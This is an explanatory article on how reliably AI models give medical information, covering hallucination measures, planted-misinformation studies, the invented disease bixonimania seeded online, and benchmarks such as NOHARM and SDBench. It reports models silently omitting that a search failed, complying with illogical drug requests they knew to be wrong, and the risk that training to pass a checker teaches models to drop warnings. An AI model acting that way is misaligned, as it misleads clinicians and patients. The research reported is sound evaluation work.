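If a missed error is only as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should not use warnings. If it is nine times as bad, the hospital should warn whenever the answers differ. If it is 50 times as bad, missing the 20 consistent errors would do so much harm that the hospital should mark every answer for checking, and semantic entropy no longer saves any work. For a question about the dose of a dangerous drug, 50 times may be an underestimate.

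The table assumes that a doctor who sees a warning always finds the error. But a doctor who gets 300 needless warnings for every 80 useful ones may start to ignore them, so a low threshold may let through more errors than the table implies. Withholding the answer avoids this problem, but the doctor still has to decide on a treatment without it.

### What the developers report

For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI measured hallucination on anonymized ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when the models had little time to reason. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. If some of the reported errors were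 GPT-5.6 Sol's own, the choice of conversations favored GPT-6 Astra.

A second test in the system card comes closer to measuring abstention. The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool doesn't work, and OpenAI counts how often the final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A medical answer written without the expected search would be risky because the reader would assume the model had looked something up.

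The system card's health-specific scores measure overall quality. On HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks for clinicians, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. On the older HealthBench, they scored 58.3 and 57.0. Answers can lose points for what they leave out as well as for false statements, so a score of 64.7 doesn't mean that the other 35.3% was hallucinated. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. GPT-6 Astra's answers on the professional test averaged 3,185 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score by 3.5 points.

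ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?* gives a hallucination rate on medical questions of 15.8% for the older GPT-4o and 1.6% for GPT-5 with extra time to reason. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also designed a small version of GPT-5 to admit uncertainty much more often than the earlier o4-mini, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument against rewarding guesses.

Anthropic also describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. The company tested Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, for factual hallucinations and separately for "input hallucinations", which presumably concern material the user supplies. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty.

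## False information in the source: the Mount Sinai tests and an invented disease

A model can summarize a medical record perfectly and still mislead the reader if the record is wrong. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai planted false details in medical cases to test how language models would respond. In the first study, published in August 2025, six chatbots treated the false detail as true in 50% to 82% of cases.

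Faithfulness and accuracy conflict when the source contains false information. One hospital note in the team's second study falsely advised patients with bleeding from esophagitis (an inflamed gullet) to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". The four summaries below are invented.

| Summary of the note | Faithful? | Effect on the next reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Advised to drink cold milk for symptoms." | Yes | The advice looks like standard care. |
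| Leaves out the milk | No, it omits an instruction | The reader doesn't learn that the patient may be treating a bleed with milk. |
| "Advised to return at once if bleeding recurs." | No, nobody gave this advice | The advice is sensible, but the patient never received it. |
| "The note advises cold milk for symptoms. Milk does not treat bleeding. Please check with the author." | Yes, with a comment added | The reader learns what the patient was told and that it is wrong. |

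The fourth summary is the best, but VeriFact treats the record as true, so it would accept the first and might flag the warning in the fourth. A developer who trained a model to pass such a checker could teach the model to leave warnings out.

### One made-up detail per case

For the 2025 study, the team wrote 300 fictional patient cases. Each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The team tested six models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1.

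If a case lists a raised level of serum neurostatin, a made-up test, a summary that repeats the result is faithful, but an explanation of what it means is a fabrication. The chatbots often gave such explanations, confidently describing conditions that do not exist. This is probably worse for a doctor, who might otherwise have taken the unfamiliar name for a typing error.

### What a one-line warning changes

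The researchers then ran the cases again with one added line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. The average rate fell from 66% to 44%, according to EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*. That is a cut of a third, although one of the senior researchers described it as cutting the errors "nearly in half".

Some of the same researchers later tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. With a warning prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%.

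| Test | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Six chatbots, 2025, made-up details | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5, made-up details | 65% | 7.67% |
| 20 open-weight models, 2026, unsafe instructions | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The GPT-5 result suggests that the model could often recognize the made-up detail but did not point it out unless prompted. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, found a similar pattern with requests that misrepresented equivalent drugs, for instance by treating a brand-name drug and its generic version as different medicines. Five leading models complied with up to 100% of these requests, although they had the knowledge needed to identify them as illogical. When Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse and should recall the facts first, or trained them on examples, the models rejected nearly all such requests.

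The last row of the table comes from a different kind of test, described in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026). The models received an unsafe instruction instead of a false fact and had to choose an action. A reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone senior helped 19 of the 20 models. But one in ten choices was still potentially harmful, and some models switched between safe and harmful answers when the researchers repeated a case.

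A patient is unlikely to add a warning to a question, so the developer or hospital would have to build it in. They would also need to check how often the warning makes the model flag true statements as doubtful. A model can misidentify a rare disease, or a drug approved after its training, as invented. If it wrongly flagged 5% of true statements, a summary with 30 of them would contain one or two needless flags on average. A test in which every case contains something false can't detect this problem, because a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

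### Hospital notes, vignettes and Reddit myths

The second study appeared in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* lists three kinds of text:

- real discharge summaries from the MIMIC database, each with one false recommendation added
- common health myths from Reddit
- 300 short clinical cases that physicians had written and validated

According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers posed each false claim once in neutral wording and ten times with a named logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning. An editorial on the study, reposted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives totals of 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

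The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*. For discharge summaries, the figure was almost 47%. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false information less often from social media posts than from discharge notes.

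The researchers concluded that whether models accept a claim depends more on how it is written than on whether it is correct. The gap between hospital notes and Reddit is weak evidence for this, because the two contained different false claims. Well-known health myths have been debunked many times online, so models have probably been trained on the corrections. They are much less likely to have been trained on a correction of a recommendation that researchers made up. Bunch (2026), in *Don’t Believe Everything Medical AI Tells You*, gives two more examples of false advice, avoiding citrus before lab tests and dissolving the laxative MiraLAX in hot water to "activate" it. More than half of the models accepted them, and both sound like the fussy instructions that patients really get.

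The rewording test is better evidence of how wording affects models because it kept the claim the same. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept a false claim. Models were more likely to accept one when it came with an appeal to authority or a slippery-slope argument, which warns that one small step will lead to disaster.

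GPT-4o did best, accepting just over 10% of the false statements, while some other models accepted more than half. Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones, as they did in the hallucination tests by Kim and colleagues. In the earlier test, however, GPT-4o went along with 53% of the made-up details. Those details were different, and the models only had to review a case, whereas in the second study they had to judge whether a recommendation was sound. A model that accepts few false claims in one kind of test may therefore not notice them while doing something else.

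### The disease that never existed

The Mount Sinai researchers put false information directly into the prompt, whereas Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, put false information of her own on the internet and waited for chatbots to find it. She invented bixonimania, a condition with sore eyes and discolored eyelids, supposedly caused by the blue light from screens. She wanted to show her students how information gets into language models, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

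In 2024, her team mentioned the condition in blog posts and uploaded two fake papers to a preprint server, a website for research that has not yet been through peer review. The papers contained plenty of clues:

- The lead author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser".
- The author's university does not exist, and neither does the city it is supposedly in.
- The text states that the entire paper is made up and that its 50 participants do not exist.
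- The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the funders include the "Sideshow Bob Foundation".

ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all repeated false information about bixonimania, the invented disease, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, a chatbot would first suggest ordinary causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It would suggest bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. Her account shows that chatbots could pass on the fake disease, but it gives no rate from which to estimate how many patients would have heard of it.

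The chatbots' answers were also unfaithful to the papers. The papers stated that everything in them was made up, but the chatbots left this out.

An article in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus then cited one of the fake papers and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the disease look more credible to the chatbots. Tangermann notes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the journal retracted the article in March 2026 and that the preprint server has taken both fake papers down.

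Whether those removals fix the problem depends on how the chatbots found the disease. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both live internet searches and the large collections of web pages that developers use for training. If a chatbot found the papers by searching, taking them down should help quickly. If it picked up bixonimania in training, it could keep repeating the name until the developer corrects or replaces the model. Several chatbots started giving corrected answers after Nature reported on the experiment in April 2026, but they might still miss an invented disease that no such article has exposed.

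### Newer models

One limitation of the Mount Sinai results is that GPT-4o and its contemporaries are out of date. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though newer ones have since replaced these. The benchmark has 10,932 medical questions with known answers. The researchers asked the models each question twice, once unchanged and once with an added false sentence supporting a wrong answer.

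Across 11 set-ups, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. About half (51.5%) of the answers that had been right became wrong. False claims that appeared to come from an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, overturned the largest share of right answers, 69.5%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a high reasoning setting, had the highest score on the original questions, 83.5%, but was less resistant to false information than GPT-5.4 at a medium setting. Gemini lost 65.0% of its right answers, while GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% on the original questions and lost 36.1% of its right answers.

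Some of the changed answers may have been defensible. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the questions judged that the original answer was still correct in 84.3% of them after the false sentence was added. In the rest, about one in six, the false sentence may have made another answer reasonable, but that is too few to explain most of the losses.

The models did much better when they saw a true statement supporting the right answer as well as false ones supporting all the wrong answers. Average accuracy was then 70.5%, almost the same as on the original questions. This supports letting a model look things up, but a real search may not return a sentence that supports the right answer so directly. The models also missed 18.7% of the questions they had originally answered correctly, but average accuracy barely changed because the true statement corrected other answers.

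Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontics questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. Of these questions, 45 mentioned something invented, such as a nonexistent type of brace. By the loosest count, 89.8% of the 500 answers contained a hallucination, but most of these were citations that the researchers could not verify. Only 13.0% contained an error that could change treatment. Each model's rate of such errors was between 10% and 16%, and the differences between models could be due to chance. All five tended to make these errors on the same few questions, so checking with a second model might not have helped much.

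### Whether doctors would do better

Doctors also pass on false information, as the copied errors in the intensive care notes showed. The Cureus article had human authors and reviewers, and none of them kept bixonimania out of it.

The Mount Sinai studies compared models only with one another, so they can't show whether models are easier to fool than doctors. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites some evidence from outside medicine, a finding by Markowitz and Hancock that language models are more inclined than people to assume that a statement is true. Doctors can also check a record by asking the patient, repeating a test, or phoning the colleague who wrote the note, whereas a model that summarizes the record usually has only the text.

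Another objection is that nobody writes "serum neurostatin" in a real chart. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classes the 2025 study as unlike real use because the researchers misrepresented facts on purpose. Real charts do contain false entries, but they usually involve real things, such as another patient's allergy or a drug with a similar name. These errors may be harder to catch than a made-up test. A model could flag "neurostatin" as an unfamiliar word, but "allergic to penicillin" looks normal even in the wrong patient's chart. The 50% to 82% therefore doesn't estimate how often models pass on real charting errors, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

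### Reporting the source and the doubt

A good system would report what the source states, attribute it, and add the reason for doubt, as the fourth summary of the milk advice does. No test described here measures all of this, but Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, measured whether a model's answer mentions the misleading statement at all, which is an important part.

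Researchers added one of two kinds of false sentence to questions from MedMisBench. One kind gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong answer, and the other only asserted that the wrong answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time after the made-up evidence and 49% of the time after the bare assertion. The assertion may have looked like a hint from whoever wrote the question, so the 49% figure is a poor guide to how the model would treat a false statement in a patient's chart.

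On a subset of 1,153 questions, they also checked whether the answer mentioned the false sentence. GPT-5.4 left out the made-up evidence in 52% of its answers and the bare assertion in 87%. The table combines these figures with how often the answers that didn't mention the false sentence followed it.

| GPT-5.4's answer | After made-up evidence | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the false sentence without mentioning it | 1% | 53% |
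| Did not follow it and did not mention it | 51% | 34% |
| Mentioned it | 48% | 13% |

The second row resembles a summary that leaves out the milk without saying so. The model avoided the false answer, but a doctor reading its reply would not learn that the record contained a mistake, which could still mislead the next person to open the record. The third row also includes failures, because an answer that repeated the false sentence as fact counted as mentioning it.

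A second model that read only the final answers caught at most 32% of the misled ones. It did best, at 78%, when it could read the full reasoning of an open model and had a description of what to look for. The leading companies do not show users their models' full reasoning, so a hospital using one of those models would have to rely on the weaker check.

The apparent source of a claim also mattered. GPT-5.4 became 71 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong answer when the bare assertion appeared to come from an authority, but only 4 points more likely when it appeared to come from the patient. Skepticism about a patient's self-diagnosis is often reasonable, but sometimes only the patient knows that their record is wrong. A model that treats such corrections with the same skepticism will rely on the false record.

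Allaf and Ozcan came closer to measuring doubt by checking whether answers about invented things expressed any uncertainty. In a sample of 50 answers that they coded twice, 27 discussed something invented without expressing any uncertainty. But the software detected uncertainty by matching phrases, so it could have counted a cautious remark about something else in the answer.

A fuller test could use the altered discharge summaries from the second Mount Sinai study, which the team offers to hospitals and developers for testing. The model would summarize each one, and doctors would check whether its summary reported the false recommendation, attributed it to the note and questioned it. The test would also need unaltered notes with unusual but correct advice, so that doctors could count the model's needless warnings.

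## NOHARM: how often AI advice could seriously harm a patient

A doctor who asks an AI system how to treat a patient needs advice that is medically correct and covers everything important, not just a faithful summary of the record. NOHARM, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions, measures both the correctness and the completeness of such advice. Depending on the system, following the advice exactly could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of the cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

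### From real consultations to test cases

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) took its cases from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question and the specialist replies after reading the patient's record. The team narrowed 4,356 exchanges from 2023 and 2024 to 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. Physicians changed details such as exact ages and lab values so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then approved every case, after adding missing details or adjusting the recommendations in 61% of them.

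In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has recovered from a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue taking it. Her next dose is in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised canceling that dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen another reaction. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one.

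To grade such answers, the team asked eight language models to suggest appropriate and inappropriate actions a doctor might take in each case. Merging duplicates reduced the 17,278 suggestions to 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

| Rating | What counts as an error | Potential harm | Weight |
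|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving it out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving it out | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Nothing, because the benefit is uncertain | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending it | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending it | Severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise it drops to a lower tier. The physicians mostly agreed, with ratings no more than two points apart for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions.

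Two of Google's Gemini models grade the answers. One finds the actions in an answer and matches them to the list, and the other reviews the result. On a sample of 1,410 decisions, the models agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other (0.80 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). Replacing the reviewer with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly the same agreement, so there is little sign that using a Google model distorted the grades.

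### How the weights change a score

In an invented case, a 72-year-old woman has a new headache and pain in her jaw when she chews. The likely cause is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause sudden, permanent blindness. Doctors usually start steroids at once, without waiting for test results. Suppose the experts rated five actions, and two AI systems answered as follows.

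| Action | Rating | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start high-dose steroids today | 9 | 24 | No | Yes |
| Order blood tests for inflammation | 8 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Arrange a biopsy of the artery | 8 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| See her again in a week | 7 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Order an X-ray of the jaw | 3 | 1 | No | Yes |

Precision is the total weight of the good recommendations divided by the total weight of all the recommendations in the answer. Recall is the total weight of the good recommendations divided by the total weight of everything the answer should have contained, here 24 + 8 + 8 + 1 = 41. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

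- Answer A: precision 17/17 = 100%, recall 17/41 = 41%, F1 = 59%
- Answer B: precision 40/41 = 98%, recall 40/41 = 98%, F1 = 98%

If every action counted equally, Answer A would score higher, with an F1 of 86% against 75%. It contains nothing wrong and omits only one needed action, but without that action the patient could lose her sight.

The F1 score counts a severe error as 24 times as bad as a mild one. Wu and colleagues did not measure this ratio, but tried many sets of weights and chose one for which small changes hardly affected the ranking of the systems. The F1 score is therefore better for comparing systems than for judging whether any of them is safe. The share of cases with potential for severe harm is easier to interpret and does not depend on the weights.

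Precision covers only recommendations that match something on the list. If a system recommended a dangerous treatment that neither the eight models nor the physicians had thought of, its precision score would not fall. This could make harmful recommendations look somewhat rarer than they are, and make omissions seem to account for a larger share of the harm than they do.

### What the advice left out

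The 2026 version of the benchmark covers 45 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The main results cover 20 of the models and all four tools. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing in every case. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the AI systems.

Doing nothing can only cause errors of omission, so the 37% figure means that 37% of the cases had at least one action that all three experts considered critical. In the rest, a system could make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous. If omissions accounted for four fifths of the worst system's 24.6% severe error rate, it missed a critical action in about 20% of all cases, or roughly half of those that had one. A doctor reading such an answer would see sensible recommendations and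 no sign that the most important one was missing.

Some omissions probably happened because nobody had asked for a complete plan. When the researchers added a prompt that encouraged completeness, the general models improved, even with a 200-word limit. The clinical tools got worse with the same prompt, perhaps because their developers had already given them detailed instructions. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor may not treat as part of the question. But leaving any one category of action out of the scoring did not change the overall conclusions.

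The grader also often marks an action as missing if the answer only implies it. An answer that refers the woman with melanoma "urgently" to her oncologist might lose points for not telling the doctor to hold the next dose, though any oncologist would consider that first. So part of the omission rate comes from a strict rule about wording, as it did in the audit of 565 notes.

The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe harm, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. As a group, they also had a higher F1 score than the four best general models. This is encouraging for tools that search the medical literature before they answer, but it may not apply to every such product, because the researchers asked several companies for access through an automated interface and could test only those that provided it. When they typed a subset of the cases into clinical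 products by hand, as a doctor would, the scores were lower than in automated testing wherever they had both results. The two rounds of testing took place at slightly different times, which may explain some of the gap. A 2026 Nature Medicine paper by Vishwanath and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that general models outperform specialized clinical tools on medical benchmarks.

Each case also came in ten variants, adding 1,000 test items. The variants changed details that should not affect the advice, such as by adding an unrelated illness to the patient's history, and specialists confirmed that the right recommendations stayed the same. Every system did worse on this test, though the clinical tools declined less than the general models. However, the analysis tracks each system's worst score as the number of variants grows, and that score would get worse even if the answers varied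 at random. The result shows that a doctor may get an unusually bad answer, but it is weaker evidence that irrelevant details make the models' answers worse.

The variants also add less precision than the same number of unrelated cases would, because a system that does badly on one version of a case tends to do badly on all of them. Given how similar the scores for each case were, a standard formula estimates that the 1,100 answers are about as informative as 116 to 183 unrelated cases. A measured rate of 2.9% could therefore easily reflect a true rate of 1% or 6%.

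Having a second model review the answer reduced errors in some arrangements. Review by a different company's model outperformed self-review by 2.6 percentage points on average, but which model did the final review mattered more than whether it was reviewing its own work. Allaf and Ozcan found that five models tended to fail on the same orthodontics questions, which would make a second opinion of little use. In NOHARM, the models' mistakes seem to have overlapped less.

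### Physicians with and without AI

Wu and colleagues then tested whether AI advice helps doctors. They recruited 101 board-certified American physicians in general fields such as internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote a plan for six of the 100 cases, two under each of three conditions:

- with internet search and medical reference works, but no AI
- with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4
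- with any resource they liked, including AI

In this crossover design, every physician works under all three conditions, so an unusually good physician raises all three scores equally without distorting the comparison. The researchers also varied the order, in case people improved with practice. The physicians' 606 plans were graded the same way as the AI systems' answers.

Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gain was modest, partly because many physicians hardly used it. Only 72 of the 101 physicians wrote to the GPT-5.4 assistant, in a total of 222 recorded cases. They sent an average of 1.8 messages in each of those cases, and sending more was not associated with a higher score.

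Comparing physicians who used AI with those who did not gives a larger difference, but a less trustworthy one, because the physicians chose whether to use the tool. Those who used it may have been more careful to begin with, or may have skipped it in cases they found hard to describe.

Even with AI, the physicians scored below the leading models working alone. The chat transcripts show that one reason is that physicians often left GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's own answers. The physicians must therefore have contributed good ideas that GPT-5.4 had missed.

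The combined score is a calculation, and no physician worked that way, so it doesn't show that doctors should copy whatever the assistant suggests. A physician may also have left something out for a good reason, or because it seemed too obvious to write down. The instructions asked for a complete plan, but someone who treats patients every day may not think to write "return if it gets worse", and the strict grader would count that as an omission. A model that lists everything has an advantage under this scoring that it might not have in a clinic, where a doctor has to find time for every item.

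### A system that asks for tests

Microsoft's MAI-DxO did much better against doctors in a test of diagnosis that Science published in October 2026. Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *SDBench*, describe how the test works:

1. The system gets a short summary of a patient that does not reveal the diagnosis.
2. It asks a question or orders a test.
3. A second model, the gatekeeper, answers from the full text of the case. If the text has no result for that test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one. Otherwise, a missing result could reveal that the patient's real doctors had not thought the test worthwhile.
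4. The system repeats this until it commits to a diagnosis.
5. A model judge compares the diagnosis with the correct one on a scale from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as right.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results for 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and a set of more typical emergency department cases.

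| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference works | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A cheaper version diagnosed 81% of the complex cases correctly, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that the physicians were generalists and that each worked alone. In a hospital, patients with such difficult cases would see several specialists. The journal also publishes cases because they are instructive, so a system that readily suspects rare diseases has an advantage it would not have in an ordinary clinic. The gap remained large in the emergency cases, which partly answers this objection.

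Good care also requires more than a correct diagnosis. In the invented arteritis case, Answer A could have named the disease correctly and still left the patient without steroids. That answer would count as correct on SDBench but as a potentially severe error on NOHARM.

### Grading by points

OpenAI's HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025, grades answers more broadly. It has 5,000 conversations about health, some with patients and some with clinicians. To grade the answers, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria, each with a point value. An answer might gain points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and lose points for recommending a harmful drug. A model judges which criteria the answer meets. The score is the answer's net points divided by the maximum possible.

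GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 on this test and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, both higher than its predecessor's scores. A higher score does not necessarily mean fewer dangerous answers, because points earned for good content can offset points lost for harmful content. For example, if a perfect answer would earn 40 points, an answer that earns 30 but loses 10 for a dangerous dose scores 50%, the same as a harmless answer that earns 20. NOHARM would distinguish the two because it counts cases with potential for severe harm.

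### When members of the public ask

In a 2026 Nature Medicine study, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well people without medical training do with AI advice. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical situations, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, with options from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use.

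When given the scenarios directly, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models had lost very little medical knowledge between the two tests, so most of the drop must come from the conversation. Participants often gave the model only some of the symptoms and did not always adopt its correct suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described a bleed on the brain in similar terms, and the model advised one to get emergency help and the other to lie down in a dark room.

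These models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but a higher score on a benchmark that supplies all the facts would not be evidence that they are.

### Why the results differ

The tests can all be right, because they measure different things.

| Test | Who collects the facts? | What counts as success? | What can a good result hide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM | The doctor who wrote to the specialist | The right actions, weighted by potential harm | A harmful idea that is not on the list |
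| MAI-DxO | The AI system | The right diagnosis | The wrong treatment for it |
| HealthBench | The person in the conversation | Points for meeting physicians' criteria | A dangerous statement in an otherwise good answer |
| Bean and colleagues | A member of the public | A relevant condition and the right level of care | Poor advice on treatment |

In the two randomized studies, AI improved the physicians' plans but not the public's answers, and much of this contrast is explained by who was using it. Physicians in the NOHARM study could paste in a case that another doctor had already written up, while Bean's participants had to describe the situation themselves. Physicians can also judge which suggestions make sense. However, they had a much newer model too, so the studies can't show how much of the difference comes from medical training.

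The difference in scoring matters just as much. MAI-DxO needs one right answer per case and can keep requesting information until a diagnosis seems fairly certain. In NOHARM, a system must give a whole list of recommendations after a single message, so it has many more chances to fall short. A company could truthfully advertise that its model beats doctors at diagnosis even if the model's treatment plans often left out something critical.

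In both randomized studies, people failed to use some of the models' good advice. A better model alone would not fix this. The advice might need to be shorter, with the critical action first, or the software might need to prompt the doctor about anything important missing from the plan. Neither study tested these changes.

### How far the results apply to patients

NOHARM measures what could happen if someone carried out the advice exactly and did nothing else, which most doctors would not do. A doctor may order a blood test that the advice leaves out, and the doctor or a pharmacist may object to a dangerous drug that it includes. The rates of 2.9% to 24.6% are therefore not estimates of how many patients AI advice injures, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them that way. The rates would be closer to the real risk for a patient who followed a chatbot's advice alone, but the cases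 are written in a doctor's language, and a patient would probably leave out some of the facts.

The comparison with doing nothing also favors the AI systems, because a doctor who does not consult AI will still do something, and may reach the specialist within days. The physicians who worked without AI are a more realistic baseline. Their lower scores suggest that AI advice, though imperfect, could help when no specialist is available.

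The standard comes from experts who mostly work at academic medical centers, and they may expect more tests and referrals than a small-town doctor could arrange. The ratings also covered only medical harm to the patient, not cost. Systems therefore lose few points for an unnecessary test unless it endangers the patient, which favors long, thorough plans. Wu and colleagues found that penalizing length barely changed the ranking, but the ranking could stay the same even if every system recommended too much.

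The cases are mostly puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not hold for hospital patients or for simple complaints. The cases also contain no images. The score does not include the quality of the clinical tools' citations, which many doctors rely on to check an answer.

Only a study with real patients can settle some of these questions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) describes a small one at a primary care clinic in Boston. Before an urgent care appointment, 100 patients chatted with AMIE, a Google system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses. Their doctors received the transcript. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's record. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three suggestions in 75%.

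Reviewers who did not know whether a plan came from AMIE or a doctor found no significant difference in the overall quality of the diagnoses or in the safety of the treatment plans. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. NOHARM scores neither quality, so a system could do well on the benchmark and still recommend plans that a clinic would struggle to carry out.

A physician watched every chat and could stop it if the patient was at risk, but never had to. With 100 patients, that result is compatible with up to about 3% of such chats needing to be stopped (0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 0.05). The physician also talked to each patient afterwards and corrected any errors, so the study can't show what would have happened if patients had gone home with AMIE's advice alone. The clinic had already excluded emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, people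 with mental health complaints and anyone whose primary language was not English. Patients needed a computer because the chat did not run on phones.

The comparison with the doctors was not fully independent either. They had AMIE's list of diagnoses before they saw the patient, which may have improved their own. They could also examine the patient, which AMIE could not do.

Microsoft plans a similar study of MAI-DxO at the same medical center, according to EconoTimes, but has given no start date. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments, which would remove one weakness of the AMIE study. To find out whether the advice prevents harm, researchers would also have to assign some patients to care without it and follow both groups.

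## Drafted replies to patients: what the reviewing doctor catches

Most medical AI products rely on a clinician to read and approve their output. Replies to patients are a good test of this safeguard. Patients send questions through an online portal, a language model drafts an answer, and the doctor edits the draft and sends it. More than 100 health systems use generative AI this way. In a 2025 simulation, doctors missed about two thirds of the serious errors in such drafts.

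### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues, who published the simulation in npj Digital Medicine, asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

- a typing error in the name of a drug
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
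- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

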